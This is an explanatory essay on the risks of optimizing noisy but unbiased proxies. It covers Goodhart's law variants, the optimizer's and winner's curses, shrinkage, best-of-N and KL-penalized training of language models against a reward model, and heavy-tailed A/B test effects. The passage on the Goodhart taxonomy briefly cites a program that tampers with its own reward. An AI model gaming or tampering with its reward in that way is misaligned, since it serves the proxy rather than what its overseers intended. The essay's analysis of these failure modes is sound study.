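# When optimizing a noisy but unbiased signal is safe and when it is not

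## What an unbiased signal is, and three ways optimizing it can fail

People often choose among options by a score that measures imperfectly what they want. An employer ranks applicants by a test, an oil company ranks tracts of seabed by its geologists' estimates, and an AI company trains a language model to write answers that a second model rates highly. Statisticians call a score unbiased if its errors average zero. Choosing the option with the highest unbiased score is often safe. But errors that average zero can still be enormous in rare cases or concentrated on the worst options, and somebody may have searched for them. A hard search for high scores can therefore lead to nearly the best option, one no better than a random draw, or something worse.

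Take a buyer who wants the heaviest pumpkin in a field and has only an old spring scale to go by. Write V for a pumpkin's true weight, U for the reading on the scale and X for the error, so that

U = V + X.

V is the true value, which the buyer wants more of but does not observe. U is the signal, or proxy. The pumpkins in this field weigh 10 kg on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 kg. The scale's errors average zero whatever the pumpkin weighs, and also have a standard deviation of 2 kg. Weights and errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A buyer who takes the pumpkin with the highest reading, without allowing for error, is optimizing greedily.

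### Two meanings of "unbiased"

E[U | V] is the average of U among options that share the same V. The scale satisfies E[U | V] = V, so if the buyer weighed every 12 kg pumpkin in the field, the readings would average 12 kg. A signal with this property is unbiased given the truth.

A signal can also be calibrated, meaning that E[V | U] = U. If the scale were calibrated, pumpkins with a 14 kg reading would weigh 14 kg on average. In this field they weigh 12 kg on average, because a 12 kg pumpkin with an error of +2 kg is nearly three times as common as a 14 kg pumpkin with no error.

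A signal with any error cannot be both unbiased given the truth and calibrated. If U is unbiased given the truth, then E[UV] = E[V²]. If U is calibrated, then E[UV] = E[U²]. If both hold, the average squared error, E[U²] − 2E[UV] + E[V²], is zero, so the signal has no error. Comparing spreads shows this more intuitively, since scale readings vary more than the true weights, while calibrated scores vary less than the true values they estimate.

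Epidemiologists use both unbiased and calibrated signals to estimate what workers have breathed in or absorbed. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* explains that they usually assume "classical" error for a measuring device, which means its readings scatter around each worker's true exposure and are therefore unbiased given the truth. When they assign everyone in a group the same estimated exposure, they assume "Berkson" error, which means the true exposures scatter around the assigned figure and the figure is therefore calibrated.

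Most measurements resemble the device. A scale's reading depends on the pumpkin being weighed, not on the field it came from, so the same scale can be used in other fields. Similarly, according to *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, an ideal dose meter would suit any study, however the true doses were distributed. Calibration, however, holds for the population on which someone established it, and for other populations only by luck. The buyer could calibrate the scale for this field by relabelling the dial, moving each reading halfway toward 10 kg (an instance of shrinkage), so that 14 becomes 12. In a neighbour's field, where pumpkins average 6 kg with the same spread, the scale's original readings would still be unbiased given the truth, but the new labels would be wrong: pumpkins at the mark relabelled "12" would weigh 10 kg on average.

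What calibration buys is freedom from disappointment. Suppose the buyer has calibrated scores for n pumpkins and takes the one with the highest score, number i\*. The scores alone settle which pumpkin that is, and given the scores its true weight averages U_i\*. So E[V_i\*] = E[U_i\*], and the expected disappointment, E[U_i\* − V_i\*], is zero. (Strictly, each score must be calibrated given the whole list of scores. That follows if the pumpkins and their errors are independent draws.)

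Scores that are merely unbiased given the truth offer no such protection, as *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves. Let j be the pumpkin that is truly heaviest. The chosen pumpkin has a reading at least as high as j's and weighs no more than j, so its error, U_i\* − V_i\*, is at least as large as j's error, U_j − V_j. The error on j averages zero, because j is defined by its true weight and not its reading. The error on the chosen pumpkin therefore averages at least zero, and in practice more. By Smith and Winkler's (2006) figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces, the highest reading among three pumpkins of identical weight is too high by an average of 0.85 of the scale's standard deviation, or 1.7 kg here.

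For yes-or-no outcomes, where the score is a probability, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that calibration gives to anyone who takes the score at face value. "No surprises" means that their average loss matches what they would expect from the score. "No regrets" means that no other way of responding to the same score would have done better on average. Both guarantees concern only the score the decision maker has, which may not be informative. If the pumpkins in a field average 10 kg, labeling every one "10 kg" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose among them.

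A natural remedy is to choose the option with the highest E[V | U]. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, shows that this removes the gap between promise and result if the chooser has correct beliefs about the values and the errors. The team doubts that a real system would have such beliefs, because priors are hard to specify and the best option usually lies outside the region where the designers have plenty of data. The pumpkin buyer knows the average of the field because somebody has weighed many ordinary pumpkins, but those weighings give little information about the pumpkins that read 25 kg.

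### How hard the optimizer searches

How much harm an error can do depends on how hard someone searches for high scores. One of several ways to search is to set a threshold, so that the buyer picks at random from the pumpkins whose measured weight is at least c kilograms. This is conditioning on a high score, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses as its basic model of a regulator who acts on a metric.

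In best-of-N, the buyer draws N pumpkins at random, weighs each and keeps the one with the highest reading. Developers do the same with language models by sampling N answers to a prompt, scoring them all and returning the top one.

Another method adjusts a whole distribution over options and charges for moving it away from where it began. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a starting distribution π₀ and an optimized distribution π,

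KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))], with y drawn from π.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide, and it grows as π puts more probability on options that were rare under π₀. The optimizer then maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. Developers usually use this objective when they train a language model to score well. The model's policy is its distribution over outputs, and π₀ is the policy before the training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) states the exact solution, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β). Each option's original probability is weighted by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. A large β keeps π close to π₀, and as β shrinks toward zero, the solution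 approaches greedy choice.

KL divergence also puts thresholds and best-of-N on the same scale. A threshold that only a fraction q of pumpkins pass multiplies the probability of every surviving pumpkin by 1/q, so it costs log(1/q): taking from the top 1% costs 4.6 nats. For best-of-N the value is

log N − (N − 1)/N.

Let u be the chosen pumpkin's rank in the field as a fraction, so that u = 0.97 means a reading above 97% of the others. For a single random pumpkin, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has density N·u^(N−1). The log of the ratio of the second density to the first is log N + (N − 1) log u. Under the best-of-N density, log u averages −1/N, so the log ratio averages log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.4 nats for best-of-10, 3.6 for best-of-100 and 8.2 for best-of-10,000, so going from 100 pumpkins to 10,000 adds less than five nats.

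The derivation assumes that no two options tie. Beirami and colleagues showed that for a language model, which can produce the same answer twice, the formula is an upper bound and can be far from the true value. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal chance, where 1 scores higher. The best-of-N policy can at most output 1 every time, so its KL divergence from the original model never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when repeats among the N samples are unlikely, as they are with long answers and moderate N.

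The methods reach different scores at the same KL. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the KL-penalized optimum shifts the whole distribution up by k standard deviations for a KL of k²/2 nats. Best-of-100 has a KL of 3.6 nats and raises the average score by about 2.5 standard deviations, while the KL-penalized optimum raises it by about 2.7 at the same KL. With normal scores, the difference is so small that it hardly matters which method one has in mind, but it can matter more with other distributions.

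### Tails, and errors that repeat

The top readings in a long search come from the far ends, or tails, of the distributions of V and X. A tail is light if the chance that X exceeds x is at most C·exp(−tx) for some positive numbers C and t, so that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. A tail is heavy if the chance falls more slowly than every such exponential, as it does under a power law. If the chance of an error above x is exp(−x), errors above 20 are about 22,000 times rarer than errors above 10. If the chance is x⁻³, they are only eight times rarer. An optimizer that keeps drawing will soon meet an error of 20 in the power-law case, but practically never in the exponential one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the error decides whether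 over-optimizing a measure is merely useless or does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that how the error depends on the true value also matters.

Errors also differ in whether they repeat from one measurement to the next. Suppose that squat pumpkins sit awkwardly on the plate and read heavy, while tall ones read light. The error then has two parts, X = A + B, where A is a fixed error that stays the same whenever a given pumpkin is weighed, and B is fresh noise that changes with every weighing. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* defines classical error in terms of this second kind, as repeated measurements that vary around one individual's true value. Averaging k weighings of one pumpkin divides the variance of B by k, because independent errors partly cancel, but it leaves A unchanged, because A has the same sign and size in every weighing.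 If B has a standard deviation of 2 kg, averaging sixteen weighings reduces it to 0.5 kg.

A fixed error need not make the scale biased. If squat and tall pumpkins are equally common at every weight, A averages zero across the field and E[U | V] = V still holds. Someone who compares average readings with average weights will find nothing wrong, even though each squat pumpkin reads heavy every time it is weighed. A search can find and exploit this kind of error because whatever raised the reading once will raise it again.

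### Regressional, extremal and adversarial failure

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the name covers at least four different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant described them more formally the following year.

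Regressional failure requires only that U = V + X, where X is independent noise. Selecting for a high U selects for both a high V and a high X, so the winner is worth less than its score. In the pumpkin field, the best of 100 by the scale reads about 17.1 kg on average but weighs about 13.5 kg. The buyer has still done well, since a random pumpkin weighs 10 kg and the truly heaviest of 100 would weigh about 15 kg. Selecting on the scale's reading therefore still helps, and selecting harder helps more. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on an online forum for AI alignment research, goes further and concludes that when the noise is unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, one should maximize the proxy as hard as possible, and that there is no Goodhart effect at all without much stronger assumptions. This is right for normally distributed errors like the scale's, but heavy-tailed noise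 is enough to make it wrong, even when the noise is unrelated to the goal.

In extremal failure, optimization reaches a region where the signal no longer tracks the true value as it did on ordinary options. Garrabrant's mathematical example starts with a proxy and a goal that follow a correlated normal distribution, then excludes all points outside a large circle. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle has radius 5. Where the proxy is 3, the goal averages about 2.4, as it would without the circle. Where the proxy is 4.9, the circle keeps the goal below 1, and where the proxy is 5, the goal must be 0. A moderate search therefore improves both the proxy and the goal, but an extreme search loses most of the improvement in the goal. Almost no ordinary draws fall near the edge of the circle, so a study of ordinary draws would find a strong and dependable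 correlation.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The model may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to data that curve only slightly in the observed range. Or the relationship may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals, who produces or selects errors that favour those goals. Suppose a grower wants to get rid of some light pumpkins, learns that the buyer chooses by the scale, and sends the squat ones to market. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the buyer's metric is the buyer's goal plus an error X, and the agent selects for the product of X and the agent's own goal. Across the whole field, the grower's goal and this product may be uncorrelated. Among the pumpkins the buyer's rule selects, they are correlated, so the buyer ends up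 serving the grower's goal. The scale's errors still average zero across the field, but they need not do so among the pumpkins the grower sent to market.

Garrabrant's remaining type, causal failure, occurs when someone changes the proxy directly without advancing the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by rewriting them.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, from the same circle of researchers, objects to the classification because regressional failure is hardly what Goodhart meant. Garrabrant's example was that height is a proxy for skill at basketball, but the best player is not the tallest. The critic replies that if taller players are better on average at every height, selecting on height makes it no worse a measure than it already was. The critic would keep Goodhart's name for losses beyond those that an imperfect correlation makes unavoidable. The objection is sound as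 history, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

The same critic finds "adversarial" too broad. It covers an executive who inflates reported earnings, a program that tampers with its own reward, and badly designed incentives that make an agent better off doing the wrong thing. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had explicitly said this category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He later concluded that failures among several agents are the same ones that occur with a single agent, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" refers to who caused the error, while "regressional" and "extremal" describe its form, so one case can easily be both adversarial and extremal.

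The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Against regressional failure, the buyer should keep taking the highest reading but expect less of it. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski argues that calibration deals with most of this problem, since anyone who repeatedly sees an estimate come out too high will stop believing it. Calibration does much less against extremal failure, because a chooser learns it from past cases, and few of those have extreme scores. Reasoning from a prior makes up for the missing cases only if the prior is accurate at those extremes, where nobody has checked it. It helps to search less hard, or to collect data on more extreme options before choosing one.

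Demski suggests choosing partly at random to guard against adversarial failure. One such rule uses the threshold described earlier and draws from the top-scoring tenth of the options instead of taking the highest. No option is then more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it was under the starting distribution. If one pumpkin in a thousand in the field reads heavy because of its squat shape, such pumpkins make up at most one in a hundred of the buyer's picks, however extreme their readings. The guarantee depends on the starting distribution, though, so it doesn't protect the buyer if a grower has filled half the stall with squat pumpkins.

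## Choosing investment projects and bidding for oil leases

A company choosing among investment projects faces much the same problem as the pumpkin buyer. Its analysts estimate what each project would be worth, and it takes the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the company should then expect the project to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased given the truth. Whether this curse also leads the company to choose the wrong project depends on whether some estimates are noisier than others, and on what else the company could do with its money.

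### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, every project is worth zero and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. With three projects the average disappointment is 0.85, as it was with three pumpkins of identical weight. It rises to 1.03 with four projects and 1.54 with ten, even though the project the company chooses is as good as any other.

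Real projects differ, so the company can also choose badly. Let c be the project it chooses and b the one that is truly best. Then

U_c − V_c = (U_b − V_b) + (U_c − U_b) + (V_b − V_c).

The first bracket is the error on the best project, which averages zero. The other two cannot be negative, because c has the highest estimate and b has the highest value. So the expected disappointment is at least zero, as it was for the pumpkin buyer. Smith and Winkler proved this result in general. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the expected disappointment is exactly zero only if the company is certain to pick the best project. The second bracket only raises the company's expectations, while the third is value it loses by choosing c instead of b.

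Suppose the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1. According to Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), the company picks the best one 73% of the time, and its expected disappointment is 0.54. About 0.32 of this is value lost by sometimes choosing a worse project, and the remaining 0.22 is the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the best project's value. The original paper gave 0.22 as the whole disappointment, which Smith and Winkler attribute to an error in their simulation. The simulation probably compared the highest estimate with the value of the best project instead of the chosen one, since the old figures for other spacings between the projects' values also match only the second component. When the projects are worth −2, 0 and 2, the disappointment is 0.21, but the original paper gave 0.05. The old table still circulates, for example in Ben-Haim's lecture notes.

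Errors that all the projects share do less harm. Smith and Winkler consider two equally valuable projects, each of which analysts are equally likely to overrate or underrate by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the company will then pick an overrated project. If the errors always coincide, the chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero. For example, two plans for developing the same oil field may rest on one estimate of how much oil is in the ground. An error in that estimate cannot affect which plan the company picks if it changes the estimated value of both plans by the same amount.

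### When the forecast is wrong and when the choice is

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the analysts' figure as noisy evidence and combine it with what the company already believed about projects of this kind. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ (the prior), and that errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Try a straight-line forecast, μ + α(U − μ), and let R be the part of V that it misses:

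R = V − μ − α(U − μ).

The covariance of V and U is τ² and the variance of U is τ² + σ², so the covariance of R and U is τ² − α(τ² + σ²). This is zero when α = τ²/(τ² + σ²). When two quantities are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so with this α the missing part averages zero at every value of U. Hence

E[V | U] = μ + α(U − μ), with α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This is the normal shrinkage formula. When errors are small compared with the real differences between projects, α is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. α approaches 0 as errors grow larger than those differences, and the estimate then moves almost all the way to the prior mean. The pumpkin buyer's errors had the same spread as the pumpkins' weights, so he moved every reading halfway toward the mean.

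Suppose a company chooses among 100 projects whose true values V and estimation errors X are both standard normal, the same setup as the pumpkin field in different units. With perfect estimates, the company would get a project worth 2.51 on average, the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws. Its actual estimates have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest estimate averages 3.55. Because α is one half, on average half of that estimate is error and the chosen project is worth 1.77.

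It could not have done better with the estimates it had. All the projects have the same μ and the same α, so shrinkage leaves their order unchanged and the project with the highest estimate still comes first. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof that choosing the highest E[V | U] is at least as good, on average, as choosing the highest U. Whatever project a rule picks on the basis of the estimates, its true value averages to its shrunken estimate, and no project has a higher shrunken estimate than the one that ranks first by it. The same argument covers any other rule that uses only the estimates. Greedy choice is therefore optimal in this case, and only the forecast is wrong, by 1.77. (With equal normal errors the order survives under any common prior, though the shrinkage is then no longer a fixed fraction.)

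The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. He writes that the optimizer is not making bad decisions, but that a naive estimate of the net value is too optimistic. In his decision tree, chance first determines a company's situation, and the company then picks the better of two options. Picking the option with the higher estimate may be right in every situation, but averaging those higher estimates gives too large a value for the whole tree. If the company uses that value to decide whether to enter the business, the overestimate can lead it to enter when it should not.

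The same thing happens whenever the company has an outside option. Suppose it can choose a safe investment worth 2.5 instead of any of the 100 projects. The highest estimate exceeds 2.5 about 98% of the time, and a company that takes it at face value will invest in that project and end up, on average, about 0.7 worse off than with the safe investment. It should choose the project only if the highest estimate exceeds 5, because an estimate of 5 shrinks to 2.5, and this happens about 2% of the time. Almost every decision to invest in a project is therefore wrong, even though the projects are ranked correctly.

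When some estimates are noisier than others, the project with the highest estimate may not have the highest expected value. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. One project has an estimate of 10 with an error of standard deviation 10, so α = 25/125 and the estimate shrinks to 2. Another has an estimate of 8 with an error of standard deviation 1, so α = 25/26 and the estimate shrinks to about 7.7. Greedy choice takes the first project, whose expected value is about 5.7 lower. The first project has only about an 11% chance of being better than the second.

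Having more projects to choose from does not fix this. Suppose the company has 50 projects with errors of 10 and 50 with errors of 1, all from the same prior. The highest estimate among the noisy projects averages about 25, but that project is worth only about 5. Among the precise ones, the highest estimate averages about 11.5 and the project is worth about 11. A greedy company takes a noisy project nearly every time. It still does better than by picking at random, since an average project is worth nothing, but it gets less than half of what it could have got using the same estimates. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an online essay, worries that philanthropists face this problem when they compare cash transfers, whose short-term benefits are fairly well understood, with research on AI safety, whose value is far less certain. The comment cites a 2012 paper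 by Denrell and Liu, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

### The winner's curse

An auction selects among several bidders' estimates of the same thing. The firm that wins an oil lease tends to be the one that has overestimated the lease's value most. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco) argued that this explained why oil firms had earned so little on offshore leases. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to avoid repeating a sale in which Arco won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. Their paper introduced the term "winner's curse". *On Competitive Bidding* later examined their hypothesis with a formal model and found that it held much more generally.

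Capen recalled in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* that he and his colleagues assumed a lognormal distribution because they had observed one in the bids. With that distribution, firms' estimates tend to differ by a multiple rather than a fixed amount. Normal errors are easier to work with and show the same logic. Suppose firms know almost nothing about the value of a tract of seabed before surveying it, each firm's estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the highest estimate wins. Our firm's estimate is $10 million. If no other firm has surveyed the tract, it is worth $10 million on average. If our firm has beaten two rivals, its error was the largest of three, which averages 0.85 standard deviations, or $1.7 million, so the tract is worth $8.3 million on average. If it has beaten nine rivals, its error averages 1.54 standard deviations,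 and the tract is worth about $6.9 million on average.

A firm that wins therefore learns that every rival valued the tract less than it did. It must allow for this before it bids, because it pays only if it wins. Against nine rivals, it should treat $6.9 million as its break-even bid, and bid less than that to make a profit. Cutting a bid below the estimate is called shading. With more rivals, winning is stronger evidence that the firm overestimated the tract's value, which calls for more shading, but a low bid is also more likely to lose.

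The correction in an auction grows with the number of rivals, but the shrinkage formula for projects does not depend on the number of projects. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, explains why the number of options may not matter. He simulated drug trials in which the prior had a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 4, so that α is 0.2. He picked one of ten drugs at random in 500 runs and the drug with the best result in another 500, then fitted a line to each set relating true effects to observed ones. The slope was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. A given result needed the same correction whether or not it was the best of ten, because someone who knows the prior learns nothing about one drug from the results of the others. In an auction, the other estimates are of the same tract, so they do provide information about its value. A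 firm can therefore lose money by bidding an estimate that is perfectly calibrated given its own survey, because that estimate is not calibrated given everyone's surveys.

Economists were slow to believe that oil companies had repeated this mistake for years. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, mentions a more cynical reading, that talk of a curse could help firms coordinate on lower bids. He also warns that "winner's curse" has two meanings. Many theorists use it for the gap between a tract's estimated value and its expected value given that the bid wins, which a sensible bidder allows for. Others, including Kagel, use it for the failure to allow for that gap.

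The US government's offshore auctions provide a test of the theory, because drilling and production later reveal roughly what each tract was worth. Firms submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder paid its own bid. On "wildcat" tracts, which lay in unexplored areas, firms could run seismic surveys before bidding but could not drill. *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions* (Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, 1987) studied 1,200 tracts sold off Louisiana and Texas between 1954 and 1969, most of them wildcat tracts. The winners made an average profit of $1.63 million per tract in 1972 dollars, before the cost of surveys and other overheads. If every firm had won every tract it bid on, at the price it offered, the average would have been $3.76 million. The tracts that firms won were therefore less profitable on average than the tracts they bid on, as the theory predicts,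 but they were still profitable overall.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau multiplied all of one firm's bids by a constant, left its rivals' bids alone and recalculated its profits. They found that most firms would have made more by bidding less. Gulf, for example, would have made $373 million instead of $290 million by cutting its bids by a quarter. This calculation relies on hindsight, and one or two lucky tracts could shift the best multiplier for some firms. Texaco had a different problem, which was that its estimates were too high even before selection. It lost $8.5 million per tract won, and it would have lost $1.2 million per tract even if it had won every tract it bid on, which selection cannot explain.

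The study also found that profits were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders. Firms may have ignored the winner's curse when there was a lot of competition. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found it equally plausible that the losses arose because a firm does not know in advance how many others will bid. If it shades its bid correctly for the usual three or four, it will have shaded too little whenever eight turn up.

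Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, got around the difficulty by counting as potential bidders the large firms that had shown an interest in the area around a tract, whether or not they bid on it. They compared the average value of tracts on which large firms bid a given amount with that of tracts the firms won at that amount. The gap, which is the winner's curse in the theorists' sense, averaged $2.73 million in 1982 dollars on tracts with up to six potential bidders and $6.13 million on tracts with more. Both figures are rough, with standard errors of $1.18 million and $1.61 million. Most of the large firms, though again not Texaco, had evidently allowed for the gap, since average profits were about the same on both groups of tracts. On the more contested tracts, the large firms bid about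 a third of what a tract was worth to a winner. They did less well on the less contested tracts, where they seem to have overestimated values when they bid more than about $1 million.

Beginners in the laboratory do much worse than the large oil firms. In a classroom experiment that Kagel describes, students bid on jars worth $8 each. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bid averaged $10.01, about $2 more than a jar was worth. In later experiments with cash at stake and feedback after each round, inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57 per auction, where correct bidding would have earned $1.90, and about 40% of them went bankrupt. Practice helped only in familiar conditions. Bidders with some experience made a profit against two or three rivals, then lost money against five or six because they responded to the extra competition by bidding more.

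Firms may also have been learning during the early offshore sales. Haile, Hendricks and Porter (2010), in *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding*, found that firms were bidding much less aggressively than in the programme's first years, though they point to other changes since 1982 that may explain part of this. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, showed that fear of the curse can also keep firms from bidding at all, so that a tract worth developing goes unsold. If a tract is worth the same to every firm, its total value does not depend on which one wins, so the questions that matter are whether the winner paid too much and whether anyone should have bought the tract. As with the company and its safe investment, the damage comes from comparing an inflated estimate with an outside option.

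### Where the prior comes from

Shrinkage requires a prior, which is itself a guess. The proof that shrunken estimates do not disappoint assumes that the true values come from the distribution the chooser has in mind. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that people usually make the prior too wide, because that is how they express their ignorance, and a wide prior hardly shrinks the estimates. Suppose the company with 100 projects believes that true values have a standard deviation of 3 when it is really 1. It will use α = 0.9, forecast about 3.2 for the winner and get 1.77, so most of the disappointment remains.

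A decision is sometimes less sensitive to the prior than a forecast is. In the earlier example, one project has an estimate of 10 with an error of 10, and the other has an estimate of 8 with an error of 1. If the prior mean is 0, the second project is the better choice unless the prior's standard deviation exceeds about 20. If the standard deviation is 5, the second is better unless the average project is worth more than about 7.5. A company that cannot defend any particular prior may still be sure that neither exception applies.

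The company can also correct the forecast without a prior, by estimating the winner's value a second time. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if the second estimate is unbiased and its error is independent of the first estimate's error, it will not overstate the winner's value on average, because the company didn't use it to choose the project. But if the company's budget is fixed, a second estimate leaves less analysis for choosing the project. If the company with 100 projects splits its analysis into two equal halves, an estimate from either half has twice the error variance of one from the full analysis. The project it picks using one half is worth 1.45 on average, instead of 1.77. And if the analysts make the same mistake about a project both times, the second estimate is no less biased than the first.

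Ben-Haim questions where the company would get its probability distributions and proposes a rule that needs none. The company sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the project that can fall short of its estimate by the largest multiple of its stated error and still meet that minimum. If the minimum is 5, the project with an estimate of 10 and a stated error of 10 can fall short by half its stated error. The project with an estimate of 8 and a stated error of 1 can fall short by three times its stated error, so the company picks the second. If the minimum is above about 7.8, it picks the first. The company no longer has to choose a prior, but its choice of minimum can determine which project it picks.

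Smith and Winkler's solution is a hierarchical prior, which treats the average value of the projects as another unknown, to be estimated partly from the project estimates. Each estimate then shrinks toward a compromise between the company's prior guess at the average and the average of all the estimates. Gelman notes that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently used hierarchical Bayesian analysis on a closely related problem, in a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's. They had many two-way decisions to evaluate, whereas Smith and Winkler had one choice among many options.

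A reader's comment under Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a summary of Smith and Winkler's paper, contains a good test case. Ten boxes hold gold coins. Each label gives the number of coins in the box plus an error equal to the difference between two dice rolls. The dice for the first box have one side, so its label, 50, is exact. The dice for the other nine have twenty sides, and the labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A greedy chooser takes the box with the highest label, 60.

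Someone with no prior idea of what such boxes hold can still tell from the labels that this is a mistake. The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. So α is about 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the certain 50. Each of the nine boxes actually held 45 coins. The correction led to the right choice, but its forecast for the box marked 60 was still more than four coins too high, because nine noisy labels are too few to estimate the average accurately.

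The method works here because the nine boxes obviously belong together. Senn shows how much this matters with an example of 100 similar drugs in one class, where the best has an observed effect of 3 and the others average 1, with an error variance of one half. The overall prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and one has to decide how to divide that variance between differences among classes and differences among drugs of the same class. If all of it lies between classes, the drugs in a class have the same true effect, and the estimate for the best shrinks from 3 to about 1.0. If it is split equally, the estimate is 2.0. If three quarters of it lies between drugs of the same class, the estimate is about 2.2, which is higher than if the other 99 drugs had not been tested.

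The spread of the results would help to decide among these answers if there were 100 drugs, but it would help very little with two, and Senn calls the dependence on the prior "disturbing". The spread also cannot show whether the drugs belong in one class. A company can learn from its records what ordinary projects are worth and how much they vary, but not whether an unusual project should be counted among them, and the project with the highest estimate is often unusual.

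## Online A/B tests in which a few changes have very large effects

Internet companies are better placed to choose a prior because many of them have tested thousands of similar ideas. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users the current version of its website and others a changed version, then compares the two groups on a metric such as clicks or revenue. V is the change's true effect on the metric, and U is the measured effect. Only chance and the change should make the groups differ, so U is unbiased given V. The error, U − V, combines chance variation from many users, so it is close to normal in a large enough test. The company can estimate the error's standard deviation (the standard error) from the data.

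How many users a test needs before its error is close to normal depends on the metric. At eBay, a few big buyers dominate average spending, so the error is slow to become normal, according to *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019). Microsoft often judges changes to its search engine, Bing, by the success rate, which is the proportion of a user's searches that find what the user was looking for. That proportion lies between 0 and 1, so no single user can move the average of millions by much.

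### The effects of changes to Bing

In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied how a company should test its ideas if most of the gains come from rare, large successes. The 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, covers 1,466 experiments at Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. Most changes barely affected the success rate. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036%, but their standard deviation was 0.063%, and the largest gain was 1.5%. In a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the middle half would span about 0.085%, and a gain of 1.5% would practically never occur. People at Bing valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to a later version of the paper, quoted in a marketing newsletter, *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

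To separate true effects from noise, Azevedo and colleagues assumed that the true effects follow a Student-t distribution. It is bell-shaped like the normal distribution, but has power-law tails, so the chance of an effect beyond x falls roughly as x^−α, where α is the number of degrees of freedom. The draft estimated α for the success rate at 1.15, and their 2019 overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, revised this to about 1.31. At both values, the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, as it is whenever α is 2 or less.

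Two measures of long-run engagement gave values of α near 4 in the same experiments, so the tail depends on the metric as well as the product. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing estimates to newer products or to fields such as anti-poverty programmes, though they also cite evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay in their overview.

### Tweedie's formula

How much of a measured effect should the company believe? Suppose the error is independent of V and normal with standard deviation s. Let g be the density of true effects and φₛ the density of the error. The density of measured effects is then

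f(u) = ∫ g(v) φₛ(u − v) dv.

The slope of the normal density at x is −(x/s²) φₛ(x), so differentiating f gives

f′(u) = ∫ g(v) · [(v − u)/s²] · φₛ(u − v) dv.

Now divide both sides by f(u). The ratio g(v)φₛ(u − v)/f(u) is the density of V among tests that measured u, so the right-hand side becomes (E[V | U = u] − u)/s². Rearranging gives

E[V | U = u] = u + s² · d/du log f(u).

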